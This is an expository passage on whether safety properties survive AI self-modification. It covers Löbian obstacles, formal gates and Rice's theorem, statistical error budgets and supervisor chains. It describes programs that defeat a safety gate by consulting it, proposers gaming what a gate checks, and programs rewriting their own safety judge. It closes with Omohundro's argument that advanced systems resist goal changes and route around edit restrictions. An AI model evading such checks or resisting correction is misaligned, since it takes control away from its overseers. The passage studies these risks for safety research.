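An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that doing nothing now is fine. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

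Each version relies on the next to press the button, so none of them does. This problem depends on the goal having no deadline. If the button had to be pressed by noon, the agent could delay only until just before noon, and an agent that slightly preferred an earlier press would press at once. The problem is still a useful test of proposed solutions, because an agent that reasons this way has been given too much trust in itself. An agent that uses ordinary set theory passes the test. It cannot prove that waiting is fine, for the same reason that it cannot approve harmless rewrites, so it falls back on pressing the button.

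Some proposals get past the Löbian obstacle but fail this test. The workshop notes *Vingean Reflection* report that one of them was "Marcello's waterfall", an endless series of theories in which each one trusts the next. Fallenstein later found an endless series of sound theories, which avoids the paradox because a sound theory cannot prove that the button will be pressed if it never is. Each theory Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so the index rises with each rewrite and the agent never runs out of theories. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a computer can check each case. Many safety properties fit that form, including Fallenstein and Soares's example that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t.

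But the agent must move to a new theory at every step, and it still cannot trust an exact copy of itself. According to the workshop notes, such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Logical agents with strict safety requirements but no such series of theories tend to want to destroy themselves instead, because they cannot prove they will be safe in the future.

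### Counting down with a variable

Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described, lets every generation keep the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its special axioms state that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement is true of κ − 1. These axioms avoid a conflict with Löb's theorem because the conclusion is slightly weaker than what the theory proved.

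Suppose an agent wants to be safe for κ steps, and its successor will act only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps. The agent can conclude only that those actions are safe for κ − 1 steps, but that is enough, because one step will have passed by the time the successor takes over. The successor can use the same argument with the same theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a later version, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). In their operating-system example, Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any versions it goes on to permit, behave safely for t updates. The current version installs v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

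```
For every t: if t nested large cardinals exist, then Safe(t, v).
```

A large cardinal here is an infinite size so great that standard set theory cannot prove any set has it. A set of that size is large enough to contain a model of HOL, a structure in which all of HOL's theorems are true. Assuming that one such set exists is therefore enough to prove HOL reliable. Assuming that t + 1 of them exist, each inside the next, is enough to prove the reliability of HOL plus the assumption that t of them exist.

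So if t + 1 large cardinals exist, a version v that meets the requirement really is safe for t updates. Since the current version installs only such versions, it is itself safe for t + 1 updates. For two updates, the count runs like this:

| Version | Updates it must survive | Large cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 2 | 2 |
| v₁ | 1 | 1 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 |

The assumptions get weaker, as they did in the chain of three theories. But here t is a variable, so all three versions can impose the same requirement in the same words, and the argument works for any number of updates. A later version may also change the replacement mechanism, provided it meets the requirement.

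In return, the designers must assume that t nested large cardinals exist for every t. This follows from the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which set theorists use fairly often but nobody can prove from the standard axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the logic, with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof, but did not build the operating system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that the theory had not revealed. The most important came from how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once.

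Model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but the workshop notes describe a situation it cannot handle. An agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same position, choose an action. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, and it would save time by choosing the same action. But the agent trusts copies only about future decisions, so it must work through the problem itself. In most of the designs, an agent also has trouble relying on its own notes. If it proves a statement, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it knows that it once had a proof, but it cannot conclude that the statement is true.

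The logician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "I have proved A" as if it were A. This solves the notebook problem but not the original one. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that relying on one conclusion is easier than affirming in advance every conclusion a successor might reach. One remedy in the paper is to forbid the successor to act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

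### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Another approach gives up certainty. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced a method that Paul Christiano had devised, in which a theory assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed it in a 2013 draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". Its central principle is:

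```
If a < P(A) < b, then P( "a < P(A) < b" ) = 1.
```

If an open interval contains the probability the system assigns to A, the system is certain that it does. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, but the system can never determine the exact value.

This small gap prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.5". If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) was below 0.5 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.6, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) is exactly 0.5, every interval around it includes values above and below 0.5, so the system cannot tell whether G is true.

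The method shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but no real machine could compute it. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the method faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems. So replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself give an agent the right amount of trust in its successors.

### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price on day n is the algorithm's probability for the statement that day, Pₙ. The defining condition is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

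Many kinds of sensible reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose exactly one of three statements is true, but nobody knows which. If their prices added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share in each, eventually pay out $1, and keep 10 cents. If this kept happening, the profits would be unlimited, so the prices must come to total $1 long before anyone knows which statement is true.

The market can also price statements about its own future prices. Let φ be a statement and m a day later than n. The self-trust theorem is roughly:

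```
Eₙ[ 1(φ) × 1(Pₘ(φ) > p) ]  ≳  p × Eₙ[ 1(Pₘ(φ) > p) ]
```

Eₙ is the market's expected value on day n, and 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Suppose the market assigns a 20% chance today to its probability for φ being above 90% a year from now. It must then assign at least about an 18% chance to this happening and φ being true. The market's current probabilities therefore imply that its later self will be right about as often as its confidence at that time suggests.

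This is close to what the proof-based agent needed but could not have. The exact theorem replaces the sharp test "above p" with one that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p, for the same reason that Christiano's system can determine its own probabilities only to within intervals. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, covers sentences like G, which are true only if the market gives them a probability below p. The market's probabilities for these sentences converge to p.

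The theorem's main weakness for self-modification is that it describes the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every probability to zero on day 23 and the algorithm would still count as a logical inductor, because it would recover later. An agent that approved a permanent rewrite on day 23 might not be able to recover. The theorem also concerns the accuracy of beliefs, so a successor with excellent beliefs can still lack the safety property.

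### Tiling without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but that did not show that probabilistic agents tile. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to prove that some of them do. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the opportunity. The definition also applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to interfere with people.

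Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses once it has seen heads, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

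In one version of the theory, an agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. It could have directly chosen any behaviour that it could get by rewriting itself. They consider this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no version of it has to trust another.

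Another version chooses one response at a time, so it must reason about choices it has yet to make, and its expectations about them can lead it to choose badly. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, though it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such cases don't arise. They also assume that each self-modification changes exactly one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify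 itself.

The result gets around Löb's theorem, but it depends heavily on assumptions that Demski and colleagues describe as severe or rather strong. It also rules out only a strict preference for deleting the judge, so the agent may still be indifferent to deleting it. As with the Gödel machine, the theorem does not protect a safety property that the utility function omits.

The next step is to drop the assumption that the agent reasons so well about itself. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, but its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is awkward for an agent that is supposed to act on its earliest beliefs. They conjecture that further conditions on those beliefs would yield a more realistic theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS,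 a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes a research plan in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other. A later version from MATS states the hope that this will produce advice for engineers who work on language models, and adds a more speculative effort to guess that advice early.

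### Whether the obstacle matters for systems that do not use proofs

One objection is that real AI systems do not act only on proofs, and neither do people. A person who decides to study medicine trusts from experience that their future self will use the training sensibly, without proving anything about their own reasoning. An AI system could also rely on experience.

Fallenstein and Soares agree that their agents are unrealistic. They expect advanced systems to use formal logic at least when they need very high confidence about a successor's code, much as engineers do for autopilot software. A system might need that confidence because it could modify itself a billion times, whereas a person makes only a few large decisions about their future self. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per change would have to be under about one in 100 billion, which a good track record can't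 easily establish.

Research on proof-based agents also provides a model of justified self-trust. Experience supports trust in a successor that resembles its predecessors and faces similar problems. Trust is harder to justify when the successor reasons differently or more powerfully, because the past record covers little of what it will do. An agent might instead argue that "my successor's reasoning is like mine, and mine is sound." For a proof-based agent, this argument has a precise meaning, and it fails. This does not show that the argument fails for every other kind of agent, but it is a reason to be suspicious of it until someone states the conditions under which it works.

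The assumptions behind Löb's theorem also apply outside mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. These logics satisfy the three conditions used in the theorem's proof and also assume, for example, that an agent never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two modified logics that avoid the inconsistency. Limits on computing power do not fully remove the difficulty, since versions of the theorem hold for proofs of bounded length.

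*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a system that estimates quantities from arguments that may be incomplete. If the system learns that a good argument exists for a quantity being large, it can treat this as some reason to raise its estimate, even without seeing the argument. It never has to accept the strict rule "if such an argument exists, the quantity is large", so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. This does not guarantee that the system's trust is well placed.

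For agents that meet the assumptions, Löb's theorem limits what they can prove in their own theory, but designers who accept a stronger theory can prove more. Fallenstein and Kumar's method would guarantee that a safety property persists through any number of updates, if the large cardinals exist, the hardware works as described and the designers have stated the property correctly. The theorem therefore does not show that every self-modifying system lacks a guarantee. It also does not apply to an agent that accepts its successors because they passed a hundred tests, although such an agent has no guarantee to begin with.

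## Whether any procedure can certify that safety survives the next change

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove in its own theory about a successor. Designers could avoid that limit by using an outside checker, which might use a stronger theory or a method other than proof. The checker would act as a gate, a procedure that takes the current version and a proposed successor and accepts or rejects the change. A gate is sound if it never accepts a successor that lacks the safety property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it.

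No program can check every possible successor and always reach a verdict, approving every safe one and rejecting every unsafe one. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which several papers from 2026 apply to self-modifying AI. One of them also concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if its behaviour stops changing, but that does not follow.

### Rice's theorem

By Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property concerns behaviour if any two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Outputting 0 on input 0 is one example. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 lines, which a program can check by counting.

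The proof shows that such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is safe, in the sense that it never deletes a file outside the working folder. Take any program M and any input w, and write this new program:

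```
1. Simulate M on w, without letting it touch any files.
2. When the simulation finishes, delete a file outside the folder.
```

The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts on w, because only then does it reach line 2. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The general proof replaces the deletion with any behaviour that changes the verdict.

The theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides every program. A checker can still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. Some programs are easy to check, such as one whose only instruction is "output 0", which clearly outputs 0 on input 0.

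### A candidate that consults the gate

Rice's theorem implies that every gate fails on some candidate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct one. Their gate has to accept exactly those successors that score higher than the current version, but the same construction works for safety. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a candidate can obtain its own text, so it can run the gate on itself:

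```
(define (solve task)
  (if (gate current-program this-program)
      (delete-outside-folder)
      (tidy task)))
```

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate deletes files outside the folder, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate only tidies the folder, so the gate has rejected a safe program and is incomplete.

Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in the proof language Lean and then tried several ways around them. One was to give the gate an easier task, where it only has to pick one good candidate from a list, given the code that generates the list. This fails too, because the generator can include a candidate that behaves badly only if the gate picks it. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flips coins, always finishes and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and return the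 more likely verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and each verdict gives the system more information about the gate. A gate that consults a person is not an algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the person may still judge incorrectly.

A system is unlikely to produce this exact candidate by accident. In a milder, more plausible case, the part that proposes changes learns to predict what the gate checks for and optimises for that.

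A designer can keep a gate sound, so that it never accepts an unsafe successor, by giving up completeness and letting it reject some safe ones. A gate that rejects everything is sound, but a more useful one accepts only a successor that comes with a proof of safety that a fixed, sound checker can verify. Moser and colleagues show that gates of this kind, including the Gödel machine's, miss infinitely many real improvements.

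For the file-tidying property, some safe programs have no proof of safety in the gate's theory. Suppose every safe program had one. A procedure could then alternate between running a program on more and more inputs, to look for a forbidden deletion, and searching for a proof that none will ever happen. One search would eventually succeed, so the procedure would decide safety for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. There must be infinitely many safe programs without a proof. If there were finitely many, a designer could add their safety to the theory as axioms, and every safe program would then have a proof, which the same argument rules out.

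### Persistence as a decision problem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a system that changes by a fixed rule, Φ, called a transition operator, which computes the text of the next program from the text of the current one. Starting from x₀, the system becomes Φ(x₀), then Φ(Φ(x₀)), and so on. The aim is to tell before each change whether a safety property will survive it.

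The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, not on how its text is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set:

```
PRESERVE = { x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe }
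```

The proof treats "has the same safety status before and after the change" as a property, which the first assumption makes a property of behaviour. The property is non-trivial because the silent program has it, being unsafe both before and after, and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. Rice's theorem therefore applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem "one level up".

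As a corollary, the paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor. It adds that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita calls this the Safety-Generality Dichotomy and concludes that only narrow AI can have such a certificate.

### Where the corollary goes too far

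The proof's hard cases are programs whose present safety is unknown, but the corollary is about programs already known to be safe, and that knowledge can be enough to determine what will happen next.

This is true of the paper's own example, where "safe" means total, so a safe program gives an output for every input. The change turns any program into one that can give an output only on input 0 and runs forever on everything else, so every successor is unsafe. A program therefore belongs to PRESERVE exactly when it is already unsafe, and no algorithm can decide that in general. But if the present program is known to be safe, the change will certainly make it unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every such program.

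A different example supports the first part of the corollary. Let "safe" mean "outputs 0 on input 0". When the successor receives input 0, it first runs the old program on input 1. If that run finishes, it outputs whatever the old program outputs on input 0. On all other inputs it behaves as before. An update that adds a warm-up run would have this form. Now take any program M and input w, and write:

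```
x:   on input 0, output 0
     on any other input, run M on w
```

The first line shows that x is safe, but x's successor is safe only if M halts on w. An algorithm that could predict whether safety persists for every program known to be safe would therefore solve the halting problem. So for some rules of change, whether safety persists is undecidable even when the present program is known to be safe.

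The second part of the corollary is false, and a small addition to the same rule shows why. Let the successor also add 1 to the old program's output on every input except 0. The rule still satisfies all three of the theorem's assumptions. Start with a program that outputs 0 on every input:

| Version | Output on input 0 | Output on every other input |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 |
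| xₙ | 0 | n |

The behaviour changes at every step, but a two-line proof by induction shows that every version is safe. Although no algorithm can predict whether safety will persist for all starting programs under this rule, a designer who chooses this starting program is guaranteed that it will.

Designers can also choose the rule that determines each successor. For example, the system could search for up to an hour for a successor with a proof of safety, install it if it finds one, and otherwise stay as it is. If the proof checker is sound, no safe program has an unsafe successor. The theorem's third assumption is then false, and a system that starts safe stays safe as it changes. Programmers have already built small systems that replace themselves in this way.

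Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a restricted rule of change can fall outside the theorem, though the restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita is more doubtful about requiring a proof at each step, arguing that nothing guarantees in general that re-certification is correct. But a sound checker does guarantee that every change it accepts is safe, although it may reject some safe ones.

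The paper also identifies a risk that applies to any gate. Because checking takes time, a new version may start work before it has been certified. The only remedy is to hold the new version back until the check has finished.

### Supervisors of supervisors

Another proposal is to have a second AI system supervise the first, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor that can observe only a limited set of inputs will miss some violations, because for any finite set of test inputs there is a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, like the `solve` that misbehaved only on accented filenames. An adequate supervisor must therefore be as general as the system it supervises. If it also modifies itself, its own reliability becomes undecidable, so it needs a supervisor too, and the last supervisor in any such chain is unsupervised.

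The paper applies this argument to debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, three proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. A weak overseer will miss some violations, and nobody can certify a strong one.

Two of the argument's assumptions are avoidable. The first is that every supervisor modifies itself by a rule that can make a reliable supervisor unreliable, so the argument doesn't apply to a supervisor that never changes. The second is that a weaker supervisor can only observe outputs on a finite set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the program's text along with a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a simple checker can supervise a far more capable system. The tower of supervisors can then end in a small, fixed proof checker whose soundness people establish once.

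The argument is stronger against supervisors that judge by sampling behaviour, such as a language model grading another model's answers. These supervisors have no proof to check, and even a fixed one can miss behaviour outside its sample.

### Whether a safety rule inside the program can be permanent

Zhang and colleagues study what a self-modifying program is able to change. In their design, a program has a kernel, which reads the program's own text, simulates it, and runs the judge and the modifying function. Replacing the kernel is delicate because the kernel itself has to carry out the replacement. They do it in three steps:

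1. **Install.** The program writes the new kernel into its own text as data, which nothing runs yet.
2. **Delegate.** It changes the setting that determines where execution begins, so that the next version starts in the new kernel.
3. **Rewrite.** The new kernel overwrites the old one, which is now idle.

Every intermediate version works, and no kernel overwrites itself while it is running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the program can rewrite every part of itself, including any safety rule. Protection by a judge is revocable, because the judge's code is also part of the program. They argue that unconditional protection requires a boundary outside the program that it cannot write to, and that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such boundary.

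The proof that a program can reach every possible text uses a modifying function that runs through all the possibilities and a judge that accepts everything. But by the paper's definitions, a program's stored judge and modifying function determine its next version, so a program with a stricter judge may never take the path that removes a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge restricts the paths a system takes. If the modifying function only edits a list of filenames, a safety rule elsewhere in the program will last forever without any outside boundary.

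The result shows that writing a rule into a program is not enough to protect the rule. The designers also need an argument that the current judge and modifying function, and all later ones, will preserve it. An external boundary is attractive because it can work without such an argument.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness (also called a scaffold). All the safeguards are in parts the agent cannot modify. They include isolated sandboxes, a check that accepts only edits to the harness, and a scan for attempts to cheat the evaluation.

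Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification is one part of a system acting on another, so the part making the change must stay fixed while the change takes place. The three-step replacement meets this requirement because the old kernel carries out the first two steps and the new kernel carries out the third.

But a part that stays fixed during one change may disappear in the next, as the toy program's original judge did. Perrier lists the Gödel machine among systems with a fixed part, which is the background it uses to prove that a rewrite is beneficial. That background stays fixed during any single rewrite, but over its lifetime the machine may also replace its axioms and proof searcher.

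Perrier mainly studies systems that can edit their own evaluators and the tests that identify them as the same system. Perrier represents updating and testing as mathematical operations and considers whether they commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. If they don't, a self-description built from those tests will usually change with each update. Some features may still survive both operations, but only under an extra condition that most features fail to meet.

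### Building safety in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They argue that designers can instead build systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. If a self-modifying program built this way can change itself only by these operations, every successor is safe by induction, and no gate has to decide whether each change is safe.

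Suppose the file-tidying program runs on an interpreter that offers only one command for deleting files, and that command refuses any file outside the folder. Every program in this language is then safe, including those that never finish and those too complicated for anyone to understand. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because it applies only to properties that some programs in a language have and others lack. Even if the program adopted the judge that accepts everything, no later version could delete a file outside the folder. However, this works only if the program cannot alter the interpreter and the interpreter can enforce the property command by command, which it cannot do for a property such as "never gives harmful medical advice".

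For properties like that, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. A judge checks each output given the input, and if it rejects the output, the system gives a harmless standard response instead. The model must always finish, or the judge will have nothing to check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always finishes, but an agent that calls one in a loop may not. They would therefore add a mechanism, such as a step counter, that forces the agent into a final state. The filter's reliability depends on the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty to define. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also miss harm that arises from a series of individually acceptable outputs.

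They also observe that if a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, someone could in principle test every input, though this is rarely practical. An input of 125 bytes, about two lines of text, has 2^1000 possible values, or about 10^301. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking one finite configuration doesn't provide a method for checking every configuration a self-modifying system might adopt. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a single method for all cases, but it doesn't prevent designers from proving one property for one family of successors.

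Moser and colleagues show that time limits also make a gate possible. If each candidate has a fixed number of steps to complete a test, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, the gate can run them all. The candidate that consults the gate can no longer defeat it, because the gate takes longer to run than the candidate is allowed. The gate is then sound and complete, but only for behavior within the time limit.

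Repeated changes can exploit that gap. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which each update makes one task faster and gets another task wrong. With ten tasks, the scores would be:

| Version | Tasks correct within the time limit | Tasks correct with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 8 |
| p₅ | 5 | 5 |

The first program solves every problem, but too slowly to score within the time limit. Each update raises the measured score, so the gate accepts it, but over the series of updates the true score falls from 10 to 5. This can happen without any candidate predicting or deceiving the gate. The suggested remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

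### Error budgets

A gate can also be designed to allow a small chance of error instead of requiring certainty, but the risk adds up over many changes. If the gate accepts 1% of unsafe edits, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent unsafe edits is about 63%. With any fixed error rate above zero, that chance approaches 100% as the number of unsafe proposals grows.

The error rate can shrink instead. An error budget sets a total risk, δ, for the system's whole life and gives the k-th test a share of it, αₖ. One possible schedule is:

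```
αₖ = δ / ( k × (k + 1) )
```

If δ is 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Test k's share is δ/(k(k + 1)), which equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the shares add up to 5% over infinitely many tests. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent, so the risk of ever making an error is at most 5%.

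*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests that share an error budget, δ. The system selects a candidate, freezes it, and reserves a share of the budget before collecting fresh comparisons with the current version. It installs the candidate if the evidence of improvement meets the threshold set by that share. The probability that it will ever install a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ.

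This guarantee holds only if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, which is why the system collects new data after choosing the candidate. The evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget must also sit in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, so the method does not cover a system that edits its own evaluator. The certificate applies to an average score. Wu and colleagues note that it does not limit rare catastrophic losses, so a candidate that does better on ordinary tasks could pass even if it deletes outside files once in a million runs.

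The method was tested on a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In one version of the task, a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The gate with the lifetime budget never did, and it reached a slightly better final result, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A gate that used a 5% error rate for every test also made no mistakes, and it needed fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate. In a separate simulation, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved changes that made no difference, and it also rejected more of the useful changes. These experiments show that the method works as described, but they do not show much practical benefit from the lifetime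 budget.

Smaller error rates require more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons are enough for one simple test. For a 90% chance of recognising an improvement of one percentage point, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 500,000 for the hundredth. This growth is slow, but halving the size of the improvement quadruples both numbers.

If the system can't keep gathering stronger evidence, it will eventually stop improving. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless change. The chance of accepting an improvement at test k is then at most 1,000 × αₖ. Over all tests, these chances add up to at most 1,000 × 5% = 50, so the system can expect to accept no more than 50 improvements, however long it runs. Wu and colleagues prove the general version of this limit.

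They also credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), who studied "bio-creep" in updates to medical prediction models. Bio-creep occurs when a regulator allows each new version to be slightly worse than the last and the losses build up. A safety gate that tolerates a small decline at each step would have the same problem. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that rewrite their scaffold but not their language model. The highest performance such an agent can reliably reach depends on the resources that verification and evaluation require.

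### Limits on gates that classify edits

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a similar limit for gates that classify edits as safe or unsafe. At each step, the system proposes a change to its parameters, and the gate measures some features of the result and decides whether to accept it. The central assumption is that safe and unsafe edits overlap, so no combination of features occurs only among safe ones. A stricter gate must then reject more safe edits as well:

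```
chance of accepting a safe edit  ≤  C × (chance of accepting an unsafe edit)^β
```

C and β are constants that depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of accepting an unsafe edit falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ, where p is greater than 1, so that the total risk stays finite. Scrivens proves that the expected number of safe edits the gate accepts is then finite too, provided the overlap satisfies a further technical condition.

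The limit can be severe over a finite period. Suppose the features reduce to a single score that follows a bell curve, and safe edits score one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones on average. The system takes a million steps with a total error budget of 1, so the gate would accept one unsafe edit on average if every proposal were unsafe. At each step, the gate can therefore accept an unsafe edit with a probability of only one in a million. Its threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe edit, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Even if every proposal were safe, only about 87 of the million would score high enough to be accepted, whereas a sound verifier that recognised half of all safe edits would accept 500,000.

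Scrivens gives an example of such a verifier. It starts with a controller, such as one that steers a robot, and a check showing that the robot stays at least a distance m from any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing the controller's parameters by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe in those scenarios, and the verifier accepts it without running a test.

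This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, but it escapes the limit because it uses the full set of parameters for each edit. No unsafe edit lies within the distance m/L, so the overlap assumption fails there. The verifier can accept an unlimited number of edits, but the guarantee keeps every accepted version close to the original controller. Going further would require a new check from a new starting point.

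Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. Scrivens estimated L from random trials and multiplied the estimate by five for caution, so the guarantee holds only if the true value is no larger than that, which the experiment did not prove.

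The long-run theorem has exceptions. If the error rate falls more slowly than any of the powers the theorem covers, but still fast enough to keep the total risk finite, a classifier may be able to accept an unlimited number of safe edits, though the limit over a finite period still applies. Neither limit applies if the features completely separate safe edits from unsafe ones. Even where the limits apply, a classifier may be good enough over 100 steps or so. The theory also assumes continuous parameters. Source code edits are discrete, so the limits do not carry over directly to agents that edit their own code.

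## Whether a system would choose to keep its goals and its judge

The gates in the previous section block bad changes after a system has proposed them. A system with no reason to propose them would be safer. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function from modification, along with whatever it uses to measure utility.

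Suppose someone tries to change a chess robot's utility function so that it also values checkers. The robot predicts that it would then play less chess. It judges that outcome by its current utility function, which values only chess, so it resists the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives this example, and the same reasoning applies to most goals. A system that adopts a new goal will act on it from then on, which will usually serve the old goal less well.

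Other self-modifications look attractive by the same reasoning, because a system benefits from a faster algorithm for as long as it runs. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubted that designers could prevent such changes. A system built to avoid editing its source code might add an interpreter on top of that code and edit programs in the new layer instead.

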